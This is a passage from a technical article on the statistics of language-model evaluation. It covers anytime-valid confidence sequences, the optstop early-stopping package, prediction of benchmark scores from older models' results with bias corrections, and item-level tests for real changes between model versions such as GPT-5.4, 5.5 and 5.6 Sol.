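Papers from 2026 apply these ideas to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds a confidence sequence for benchmark accuracy and uses predictions of the model's answers to choose which questions to ask. *CELEUS* points out that intervals from other adaptive methods for choosing questions generally don't stay valid if the evaluator keeps checking them and stops when they look good. For rankings based on which of two answers people prefer, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* controls the chance of any false ranking claim at every point during monitoring.

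### When the pass rate changes

Some confidence sequences remain valid when the pass rate changes, but they then estimate an average. After *t* trials, Howard and colleagues estimate the average of the trials' expected outcomes, each given what came before that trial. The trials don't have to be independent or share a pass rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a large-sample version that estimates the same kind of average.

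The confidence sequences in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) have the stricter condition that every trial must have the same expected outcome, given the trials before it. The spread of outcomes may change, as it does in one of the paper's simulations, but the guarantee no longer holds if an update changes the pass rate.

Even a valid interval for the average can mislead readers about the current model. If a model passes 85 percent of 900 trials before an update and 65 percent of 100 trials after it, the average is 83 percent. The confidence sequence tuned to 1,000 trials gives an interval of about 79 to 87 percent. This interval contains the average, but even its lower end is about 14 points above the current model's pass rate. The average would fall to 75 percent only after 900 trials of the new model.

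A confidence sequence can sometimes reveal that the pass rate has changed. If the rate is constant, all the intervals should contain it, so a tester can keep only the range they share. When no value is left in that range, Howard and colleagues consider drift the likely explanation. But this check is slow. In the example, if the results closely follow the true rates, the shared range becomes empty only about 500 trials after a 20-point drop. The endpoint monitoring described earlier would often detect the change much sooner.

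### Stopping when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a free software package that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method, which uses Bayesian intervals, like the Beta intervals in the previous section, with a default probability of 97 percent.

The package can stop repeating an item, or stop testing a whole grouping such as one model on one benchmark, once the corresponding interval is narrow enough. At the grouping level it uses a hierarchical model, so estimates for items with few trials also use data from the other items. A target width of 0.05 means the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

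A second rule covers groupings whose intervals narrow too slowly to reach the target. The software fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths, 15 by default, and stops when the slope is almost zero and the narrowing isn't speeding up again. Pilditch tested this stabilisation rule on artificial data with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default, and it stopped all nine tests early, saving 75 to 81 percent of the trials. With the default settings, it would not have stopped any test in his main experiment, so its behaviour in ordinary use is still unknown.

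To avoid missing rare successes, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated pass rate is below 1 percent. In an artificial test with a true rate of 0.65 percent, the package stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 percent without this safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent with it.

In that test, the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10 percent, but the default limit is 1 percent. If the software applies the limit to the same estimate it reports, 2.7 percent would be too high to trigger the default safeguard, and the test could still stop after 120 trials. A tester looking for rare dangerous successes should therefore consider raising the limit.

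### What optstop saved in nine settings

The main experiment tested three types of score, each at low, middle and high performance. For pass/fail scores, Pilditch used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5 percent correct) and GPT-4o on both GPQA-Diamond (about 50 percent) and the general-knowledge test MMLU (about 83 percent). For ratings from 0 to 10 and for continuous scores, he used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks and varied performance by limiting answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each setting had about 200 items with ten trials per item.

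| Type of score | Range of savings | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59–84% | 73% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% |

The scores stayed close to those from the full runs, with an average absolute difference of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale and a maximum of 2.2. In a pooled analysis of all nine settings, the estimated average effect of stopping early was 0.03 points, with a 97 percent interval from −0.2 to +0.3. Individually, six settings met Pilditch's standard for equivalence, and the other three were too uncertain to decide.

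These savings are measured against a plan with many trials per item, so a tester who had planned two per item could have saved much less. The item-level rule also cannot have contributed much to the pass/fail results. By the paper's formula, an item with ten successes in ten trials still has an interval about 25 points wide, so a 5-point target would not stop testing on that item.

### How valid are the intervals?

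Pilditch relies on the Bayesian principle that the result depends on the data and the prior, but not on the tester's reason for stopping. He notes that this applies strictly only to the grouping-level model, because the item-level prior changes with the data. Even for the grouping-level model, the principle doesn't guarantee that 97 percent of such intervals will contain the true value in repeated tests. With pass/fail scores, a lucky or unlucky streak moves the estimate towards 1 or 0, which also narrows the interval and makes stopping more likely.

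In a separate simulation, Pilditch checked how often 94 percent intervals contained the true pass rate. For true rates between 10 and 90 percent, only about 80 percent of the intervals did. He attributes the shortfall to the limited samples and the indirect way the model estimates the population average. Early stopping can't be the cause, because every simulated test ran to a fixed size of 20, 50 or 100 items with ten trials each.

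The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy explains nearly all of the shortfall in coverage. The software calculates an interval for the average pass rate of the sampled items, but the simulation checks whether that interval contains the average over the whole population of items. The simulated items had an intraclass correlation of 1/11, so with ten trials per item, the score's variance around benchmark accuracy is half its variance around generalized accuracy. A 94 percent interval based on the smaller variance contains the population average about 82 percent of the time.

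Real items can differ much more. Zhou and colleagues found a median intraclass correlation of 0.74 on programming problems, and with that value the same calculation gives a coverage of about 27 percent. Testers can reasonably use optstop's interval for the items they ran, but not for the wider capability.

The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of trials within a grouping carries no information. Pilditch asks for items to be presented in random order and names "model drift during evaluation" as a possible violation. The institute's testing software, Inspect, can shuffle items but doesn't by default. Order can affect the savings a lot. When Pilditch replayed the recorded results in 15 random orders per setting, the savings for 0-to-10 ratings rose to about 96 or 97 percent.

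None of the validation measured the effect of a model update. In what AISI calls shadow mode, the test runs to the end while the software records where it would have stopped. Pilditch compared the score at that point with the score from the same full run. This measures the effect of leaving out later trials well, but the full run is a sound reference only if the model stayed the same.

Suppose the pass rate falls from 80 to 70 percent after trial 400 of 2,000, and the software would have stopped at trial 815, as it did on GPQA-Diamond. The shortened score would be about 74.9 percent and the full score 72.0. Comparing the two scores would give an error of 2.9 points, but the shortened score would be 4.9 points above the current model's rate. If the update comes after the full run has ended, the two scores can match exactly and both be out of date. The random replays have the same limitation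 because they only rearrange trials from the same run.

An update can cause another problem when the item-level rule is active. The software may stop repeating items that the old model passed consistently, so the new model answers mostly the uncertain ones. If the update made the model worse on the easy items, the test would then be unlikely to detect the decline.

### What to do about a change during a run

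Shuffling the items keeps their difficulty unrelated to when they are run. If a test goes from easy to hard, a falling score could mean harder items or a worse model. With a random order, the trials before and after an update cover similar items, so the tester can compare the two sets of trials. But shuffling doesn't make the old and new models interchangeable, and the score from a test that stops early after an update still averages the two models' results.

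Dividing the run into blocks by time, such as complete passes through the items, makes the comparison more precise. The tester then applies the stopping rule only between passes. In the 200-item science test, the difference between two passes' scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so comparing them at the 5 percent level would detect a 7-point drop about four times in five. Detecting smaller drops takes more passes on each side. Comparing every pair of neighbouring blocks means checking repeatedly, so those comparisons also need a stricter threshold.

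Once there is good evidence of a change, it is safest to restart the count for the new model. In Wald's test, this means setting the ratio back to 1. The model whose success rate dropped to 0.80 after fifteen successes then needs twenty straight successes to pass instead of five, or more if it fails along the way, and its chance of passing falls from 57 percent to just under 10.

A tester must not restart a test because of its pass/fail results. A tester who sees a run of failures, suspects an update and starts again is giving the model another try. If a bad model has a 10 percent chance of passing each try, it will pass at least one of three independent tries 27 percent of the time. A company announcement or an alarm from separate endpoint monitoring is a better reason to restart. If the monitoring shows only that the model changed between two and three o'clock, the tester can assign trials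 before two to the old model and trials after three to the new one, and leave out those in between.

Howard and colleagues point out that restarting suddenly replaces a precise estimate with almost no information, and that the estimate just before the restart may already have been misleading. Keeping both sets of results, each labelled with its dates, preserves what the tester learned about the old model. If the budget runs out before the new count reaches a boundary, the right verdict on the new model is "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj allows alongside pass and fail.

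## Can results from older models replace trials on a new one?

A stopping rule uses only the new model's own results, but a tester can also use results from older models. If dozens of them have already attempted the same items, the tester could run the new model on 100 items and predict how it would do on the thousands of others. These predictions are accurate when the new model performs much like the old ones, but often badly wrong when it is stronger. A statistical correction removes this bias, and the tester then saves more trials when the old results predict the new ones well.

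### What older models reveal about the items

The tester starts with a table of older models' results, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. The tester uses this table to choose a coreset, a small subset of items to run on the new model, and to work out how to predict the model's full score from its results on those items. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used 100 of the roughly 14,000 items in MMLU to estimate models' full scores, with an average error under 2 percent.

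One way to choose the items is to cluster those that the older models tended to pass or fail together. The new model attempts one item from each cluster, and that result counts for the whole cluster. In a 10,000-item test, an item chosen from a cluster of 300 gets a weight of 3 percent.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose benchmark items one at a time. They prefer items whose results correlate with the older models' overall scores without duplicating the items already chosen. A regression fitted to the older models then predicts the new model's score on the full benchmark from its results on the chosen items.

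Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, predicts success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, β<sub>i</sub> sets the difficulty of item *i*, and α<sub>i</sub> is how strongly success on that item depends on ability. The tester estimates α and β from the older models and holds them fixed. The tester then estimates the new model's θ from its results on the coreset and uses the formula to predict its results on the items it didn't attempt. If α and θ are both 1, the predicted pass rate is 73 percent on an item with β = 0, 27 percent with β = 2 and 5 percent with β = 4.

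The same formula allows adaptive item selection, in which each result influences the choice of the next item. An item's information about θ is α²*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the predicted pass rate. With equal α, an item the model has a 50 percent chance of passing is therefore about five times as informative as one with a 95 percent chance.

All these methods let the new model be better or worse than the old ones, but they assume that results on different items are related in the same way as before. Suppose each older model either passed or failed all of a group of 300 calculation-heavy items, and a new version learns a method that works on half of them. The result on one item can then no longer represent the whole group. *tinyBenchmarks* warns that clustering on older models' results can be unreliable.

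### What happens when the new model is stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. In the main comparison, each method could test a new model on only 50 items. When the models were split at random into "old" and "new", a plain average over 50 random items missed the full score by 4.8 points on average, while a regression on 50 random items missed by 2.9. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one lowered the error only to 2.7 points, so item selection helped much less than the regression.

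When the weakest half of the models served as the old ones and the top 30 percent as the new ones, the plain average did about as well as before, with an error of 4.6 points, but the regression's error rose to 13.6 points. With 200 items, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's fell only to 11.1. More trials reduce only random error, and most of the regression's error was bias from the older models.

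Suppose every older model failed the hardest 200 of 1,000 items. A regression fitted to those models' scores effectively assumes that the new model will fail them too. If it passes half of them, its true score is 10 percentage points higher than predicted. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it.

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open-weight models. They fitted each method to 30 older models and ran the new ones on 10 percent of the items. The appendix gives these average absolute errors, in percentage points:

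| Method | New models similar to old | Top 30%, fitted on bottom 70% | Top 30%, fitted on bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Clustering alone | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Plain random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with correction | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The method that did best on similar models did worst on stronger ones. In both extrapolation tests, a plain random sample beat every method except the corrected one, whose lead is uncertain because the two methods' 95 percent intervals overlap. When ranking models, the regression put 8 percent of pairs in the wrong order among similar models and 24 percent among the top models when fitted on the bottom half. The random sample got 12 percent of the top-model pairs wrong.

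Predictions were much more accurate for models from an unfamiliar developer than for models that scored higher than the older ones. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models, such as Google's or Meta's, out of the older group, the best method's error stayed at about 1.5 points. Prediction may therefore work for a minor update that leaves the model's ability about the same, but the tester can't know before testing whether the ability has changed.

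The two studies are not fully independent, because Bowyer and colleagues reused leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had processed. In both, the "new" models were the strongest ones in an existing collection. Neither study shows how large the error would be for a frontier model released today, but the bias has a clear mechanism that would also apply to such a model.

### Predicting whole benchmarks from a few scores

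Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, are more optimistic. They predict total benchmark scores instead of results on single items, and ask whether a tester who has run a few benchmarks needs to run the rest. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, or 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In the subsets they found with no missing scores, two underlying factors explained more than 90 percent of the variation among models.

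The BenchPress method converts scores to log odds and describes each model and each benchmark by two numbers. It fits those numbers to the known scores, then uses them to calculate the missing ones. When the researchers hid known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. It was 3.9 points with five benchmarks chosen to be most informative, including GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but the researchers chose those five using the same table.

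In the test closest to real use, BenchPress predicted scores for 27 newer models, using only the scores of models released before each one and five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. On a benchmark where a model scores 50 percent, running about 50 random items once each would give the same median error. Prediction therefore saves substantial effort on benchmarks made up of long agent tasks, but little on multiple-choice benchmarks. It is also too imprecise to reveal a 3-point decline after an update.

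Some of the error comes from the public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning a test with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different harness can change it by more than 5. Developers' own figures may also be too favourable. BenchPress predicts the score that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

A prediction's reliability depends on how many scores the table has for that model and that benchmark, whether it includes similar models and related benchmarks, and how recent its models are. BenchPress combines these factors with the disagreement among several prediction methods to give each prediction a trust probability and a 90 percent interval. Scores are hardest to predict for a new type of model on an unusual benchmark. The researchers dropped benchmarks with scores for fewer than eight models,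 so the reported errors don't cover the rarest tests. This would often exclude private tests of dangerous capabilities, which have few published scores.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models through numerical representations of their answers, so the older models need not have attempted the same items. This makes more old data usable, but its predictions still depend on how earlier models behaved.

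### How a correction restores validity

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and we predict from older models' results that a new model has a 40 percent chance of passing each one. The new model attempts 100 items chosen at random and passes 70. Using the prediction for the other 900 items gives an estimated pass rate of (70 + 360)/1,000, or 43 percent. But the pass rate on the sampled items was 30 percentage points higher than predicted. Adding this difference to the prediction gives an estimate of 70 percent.

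In general, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac1n\sum_{j\in C}(z_j-\hat p_j)$$

where *N* is the number of items in the test, *n* is the number in the random sample *C*, *p̂<sub>j</sub>* is the prediction for item *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the new model passes and 0 if it fails. Statisticians call this augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It is the corrected method in the table above.

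In the example, the correction returns the sample average, because the prediction is the same for every item and so carries no information about which items are easier. Now suppose the older models' results predict pass rates of 70 percent on half the items and 10 percent on the other half, while the new model's true pass rates are 95 and 45 percent. The predictions are still far too low, but they separate the easier items from the harder ones, so the variance of *z* − *p̂* is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for *z* alone. A corrected sample of 100 items is then as precise as an uncorrected sample of 140.

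The correction depends on how the tester chose the sample. In a random sample, the average prediction error is an unbiased estimate of the average error over the whole test. If the tester instead picks the 100 most informative items from a test of 1,000, the predictions may be much more or less accurate on those items than on the other 900. The tester therefore can't use a coreset chosen for its predictive power to make this correction.

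The gains in the extrapolation test were modest. Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, lowering the average error from 4.6 to 4.0 points with 50 items. With 200 items, the advantage shrank to 2.3 percent. Using 100 items instead of 50 for the plain average helped more, lowering the error to 3.1 points.

They also write that even among similar models, a random sample of twice as many items gives a lower error than every method. This contradicts their own averages, in which 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points and the best method gave 2.7 with only 50.

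### Using history to choose the items

A random sample can give items different chances of being picked, as long as the tester knows those chances. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) sample this way with a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ).

FAQ extends item response theory to several abilities. It describes each older model by a list of abilities and each item by how much it draws on each of them. FAQ first estimates a new model's abilities as the average of the older models' abilities, then updates the estimate after each result. Before every trial, it gives each item a probability of coming next, which never falls below a small minimum. Early in the run, it favours items that would most improve the estimate of the new model's abilities. Later, it favours items whose predicted pass rate is near 50 percent, since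 those contribute the most uncertainty.

If trial *t* uses item *i*, which had probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of being drawn, it gives the estimate

$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_i-\hat p_i}{N q_i}$$

and the final score is the average of these estimates. Dividing by *Nq<sub>i</sub>* compensates for the uneven selection, so the prediction error on an item with twice the uniform probability counts half as much. The predictions use only earlier trials. Each φ<sub>t</sub> therefore equals the model's accuracy on average, even if the predictions are poor. The 95 percent interval relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonably large number of trials.

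Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on saved results from about 4,400 leaderboard models, using the half released earlier as historical data and the later half as new models. With complete historical data, FAQ's intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many trials. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,000 items, FAQ needed 1,500 trials to match the interval width that uniform sampling reached with about 7,500. Coverage was close to 95 percent and did not decline systematically for newer or stronger models. At the smallest budgets, coverage was less than 1 percentage point below 95 percent.

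Among the stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' study, AIPW's gain was equivalent to running only about 1.3 times as many trials. FAQ's gain was likely larger in part because its data were split by date, which leaves many new models with close counterparts among the older ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed such counterparts. FAQ also had data from up to 2,200 older models. Wu and colleagues also tried FAQ on GPQA without any older results for that benchmark, using item descriptions from similar MMLU-Pro questions instead, and the gain was at most 1.32 times. These figures don't include the additional trials on other models needed to tune the method.

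FAQ's interval is valid for a number of trials fixed in advance. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar combine the same kind of predictions with confidence sequences, so the tester can stop at any point. For each candidate accuracy *m*, their method keeps a running measure of the evidence against it, much like the ratio in Wald's test. In one version, each trial multiplies this measure by

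$$1+\lambda(\phi_t-m)$$

where the method sets λ before the trial, within limits that keep the factor from going below zero. If *m* is the true accuracy, the factor averages 1, so the measure has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains the candidates that haven't reached 20, and the method prefers items likely to eliminate the values at its two ends.

Poor predictions make this interval narrow more slowly, but it remains valid. In simulations with 500 items, Hsu and Shekhar needed more trials when the new model differed more from the old ones. No rule for choosing items was best in every case, and uniform sampling was often competitive. One reason is that an item with a very small selection probability gets a very large weight when selected, which requires smaller values of λ throughout.

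The evidence for this method is still limited. All the new models in the simulations were synthetic. The program also checked only a grid of 200 or 400 candidate accuracies, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say does not in general produce a valid confidence sequence. Coverage was consistent with 95 percent, but the simulations had few repetitions.

### What these methods still assume during the run

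The intervals from FAQ and the sequential method are valid even if the new model doesn't resemble the old ones, but only if the new model stays the same while the test runs. Wu and colleagues assume that the model either always passes a given item or always fails it, which matters because FAQ can draw the same item more than once. If answers vary but the pass rates don't, FAQ's estimate is still unbiased for the average pass rate. Hsu and Shekhar assume that each item has a fixed pass probability and that outcomes are independent.

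Each φ<sub>t</sub> estimates the accuracy of the version that answered trial *t*, so if the model changes partway through, FAQ's final score averages the two versions' accuracies, like any pooled score. The predictions for the remaining trials also start from abilities estimated on the old version, which makes them less useful.

Adaptive selection makes a model update harder to spot in the raw results. As a run goes on, FAQ increasingly selects items with predicted pass rates near 50 percent, so a strong model's raw pass rate can fall even if the model hasn't changed. A tester who suspects an update should compare the average of φ<sub>t</sub> before and after the suspected date, because φ<sub>t</sub> adjusts for the changing mix of items. This requires saving the selection probability and the predictions for every trial.

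### Recalibrating item difficulties with anchor items

Estimates of item difficulty also go out of date. FAQ learns its item descriptions from older models and then freezes them. Wu and colleagues leave updating them to future work and note that updates could improve efficiency without affecting validity. In uncorrected item response theory, however, outdated difficulty estimates can bias the score.

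Difficulties re-estimated from new models alone may not be on the same scale as the old ones. With α = 1, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted pass rates unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero lies. Educational testers handle this with anchor items, which both the old and the new test-takers attempt. They assume that the anchors' average difficulty hasn't changed and shift the new scale until that average matches its old value.

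For example, suppose each calibration sets the average ability of its own models to 0, and the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 in the old calibration and −0.7 in the new one. The tester adds 1.2 to all the new abilities and difficulties to match the old scale. The new models' average ability is then 1.2, compared with 0 for the old models. On an item with difficulty 0 on that scale, a typical model's pass rate has risen from 50 to 77 percent.

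The tester can then look for anchors that have moved relative to the others. If one had a difficulty of 1.0 before and has −0.8 after the shift, it has become much easier than the general improvement explains. The item may have leaked into training data, or the new models may have gained a skill it requires. Either way, it should no longer serve as an anchor. The check fails if most of the anchors have leaked, because the shift then counts the leak's effect as higher ability. Anchors also need a range of difficulties, since items that every model passes can't place a stronger model on the scale.

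Recalibration needs results from several new models, but there may be only a few at the frontier. If six new models attempt an anchor once each, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is at least 0.8, so even a shift of 1.8 could be due to chance. Bowyer and colleagues found that their selection method performed poorly when it had only 15 older models to learn from. A tester with a single new model can estimate its ability, but can't separate changes in the items from that model's particular strengths. In that case, the tester can use the old difficulties as rough predictions and correct them with a random sample of items from the whole test.

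## How can a real change between versions be told from noise?

Two versions of a model rarely get the same score, even if the update changed nothing that matters. A tester who runs both versions on the same items and compares the results item by item can detect much smaller changes than one who compares only the total scores. With enough trials per item, the tester can also identify the items on which performance changed.

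### Comparing two versions on the same items

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 many times on the same 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. They also drew one trial per question and model at random to see what a single run of each question would have found. In those trials, 27 questions went from wrong with GPT-5.4 to right with GPT-5.5, and 20 went from right to wrong. The other 453 did not change, so GPT-5.5 scored 1.4 percentage points higher.

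If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points. That is too large, because both versions faced the same mix of easy and hard questions. Only the questions with different results affect the difference. If *c* items out of *N* are gained and *b* are lost, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{c-b}{N},\qquad SE\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

Here the standard error is √47/500, or 1.4 points.

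McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the same idea. If the two versions are equally good on average, each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so 47 changes are like 47 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(27-20)^2}{47}=1.04$$

and it would have to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5 percent level. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 20 happens about 38 percent of the time by chance, and the tester would have needed 31 gains among the 47 changes to rule chance out.

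This doesn't mean the versions are equally good. In Xu and Wu's full data, the gain is 2.3 points. If the true gain is that size and about 9 percent of items change between right and wrong, a single-trial test on 500 items would detect the gain only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,400 shared items, or about 6,800 per version if the tester ignored the pairing.

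Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether compression had harmed open-weight models. On about 25,000 items, rerunning Llama-3.1 8B with the same settings changed the result on 1.3 percent of items, and using different hardware or software changed up to 2.8 percent. None of these reruns showed a significant loss. When the team stored the model's working memory of the text at lower precision, 9.0 percent of results changed and the score fell by 0.8 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. Another compressed version changed 8.7 percent of results with no loss in score. A tester therefore can't judge an update by the number of changed items alone, because the change in score depends on how unevenly those items split between gains and losses.

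Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points on a larger model. The evidence for that drop is weaker, because its smallest p-value was 0.025 and the team ran three tests on each of more than a dozen altered models. With that many tests, one such result could easily occur by chance.

The coin-toss argument also holds only if items flip independently. Anthropic warns that ignoring clusters of related questions can make two equally capable models look different.

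### Why one item needs repeated trials

McNemar's test checks for a change across the whole set of items, so it can't show whether a particular item changed. With one trial per version, an item with a constant pass rate of 50 percent gives different results half the time. An item whose pass rate falls from 90 to 50 percent shows up as a loss only 45 percent of the time, and as a gain 5 percent of the time.

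With several trials per version, the tester can use Fisher's exact test on each item. The test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the same passes and failures were assigned to the two versions at random. With one trial per version, this p-value is always 1. Even a change from all failures to all passes needs four trials per version to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Two Mythos Preview snapshots solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a p-value of 0.37.

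### Judging hundreds of items at once

Testing 500 items creates a new problem. If none of them has changed and the tester uses the 5 percent level for each, up to 25 will look changed by chance. Xu and Wu dealt with this by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the items a tester declares changed. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

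$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\times\frac{k}{m}$$

The tester then counts the *k* items with the smallest p-values as changed. If *m* items are tested with a cutoff of *t*, at most about *mt* unchanged items fall below the cutoff on average. When *k* items fall below it, the share of false discoveries is therefore roughly *mt/k* at most, and the rule keeps that at 5 percent. With 66 discoveries among 500 items, the cutoff is 0.0066, so an item that passed 25 of 50 trials with one version would have to pass about 40 of 50 with the other to count as changed.

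Xu and Wu also required the pass rate to move by at least 20 percentage points. In the SuperGPQA comparison, lowering that minimum to 10 points would have added only two items to the 66.

As a check, Xu and Wu built a permutation null, which estimates how many items the whole procedure would classify as changed if the versions were identical. For each item, they pooled the 100 trials from both versions, randomly labelled 50 as "old" and 50 as "new", and reran the classification, repeating this 1,000 times. In at least 95 percent of the repetitions, no item qualified as changed, so they conclude that every change they found exceeds the noise.

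That conclusion is a little too strong, because around three of the 66 changes could still be false alarms. The permutation result confirms only that the procedure works as designed on these data. When nothing has changed, every discovery is false, so a procedure with a 5 percent false discovery rate should find nothing at least 95 percent of the time.

### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The full study ran 900 items 50 times on each of three models, for a total of 135,000 responses. Besides the SuperGPQA questions, it used 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard and all 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Xu and Wu kept every request setting the same except the model's name, much as a company would if it upgraded to a new model without changing its own code.

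| Update | Benchmark | Score change, points | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse | Items too uncertain to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
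| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

All nine comparisons had both reliable gains and reliable losses. The last three rows reuse trials from the other six, so this is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be. In the SuperGPQA example, 66 questions changed, with 41 gains and 25 losses. Comparing single trials had found only 27 gains and 20 losses, an unremarkable difference.

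The 2.3-point gain is clear for those 500 questions, because with 50 trials per question its standard error is below half a point. For other questions of the same kind, the standard error could be as high as 1.4 points, so the gain is less certain. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose 8.4 points on the questions SuperGPQA labels easy, 2.7 on the middle ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. Most subjects have too few questions for their separate results to be useful. For example, the military science score appears to fall 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the sample has only four military science questions.

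Across all nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes. Single trials missed 232 of these changes and showed 18 in the wrong direction. Of the 396 items that flipped in single trials, 43 percent had not reliably changed.

Single trials can exaggerate a real change as well as miss one. On IFBench, single trials showed a gain of 7.7 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then a loss of 7.3 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both differences are significant by McNemar's test and have the right sign, but the 50-trial figures are +1.9 and −3.9. Both comparisons used the same GPT-5.5 trials, so a GPT-5.5 score that was high by chance would have inflated both differences.

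### Few informative items in familiar benchmarks

Xu and Wu avoided the best-known benchmarks because the three models had little room to change on them. They screened eleven candidates, drawing 30 items from each and running every model ten times per item. They counted an item as informative if at least one model passed between one and nine of its ten trials.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Informative items out of 30 |
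|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH hard (chosen) | Mathematics | 21 |
| IFBench (chosen) | Following instructions | 17 |
| OlymMATH | Mathematics | 16 |
| SuperGPQA (chosen) | Knowledge | 13 |
| OlympiadBench, text problems | Mathematics | 11 |
| ComplexBench (screening incomplete) | Following instructions | 11 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Knowledge | 8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 8 |
| SuperGPQA, hard questions only | Knowledge | 7 |
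| IFEval++ | Following instructions | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 2 |

Thirty items give only a rough estimate. For GPQA-Diamond, the 95 percent interval for the informative share runs from 12 to 46 percent, so the true share may not differ much from SuperGPQA's. For MMLU-Pro, the upper limit is about 22 percent, so at least three quarters of its items probably provide no information about these updates. An item that every model always fails is as uninformative as one that every model always passes, so harder questions aren't necessarily better.

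The screening rule can miss the largest possible change. If one version fails an item in all ten attempts and the next passes it in all ten, no model falls in the middle range, so the rule counts the item as uninformative. Xu and Wu's figures of 12 to 24 percent changed items also probably overstate what a tester would see on an older benchmark, as they acknowledge, because they picked the benchmarks with the most room for movement.

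A tester can also screen individual items. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and proposed dropping the items whose result never varied, nearly half of the 12,032. The remaining items still contained 86 to 89 percent of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. This screening suits small alterations of one model, but a tester checking a new version still needs some items the old version always passed in order to catch declines.

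### Version or timing?

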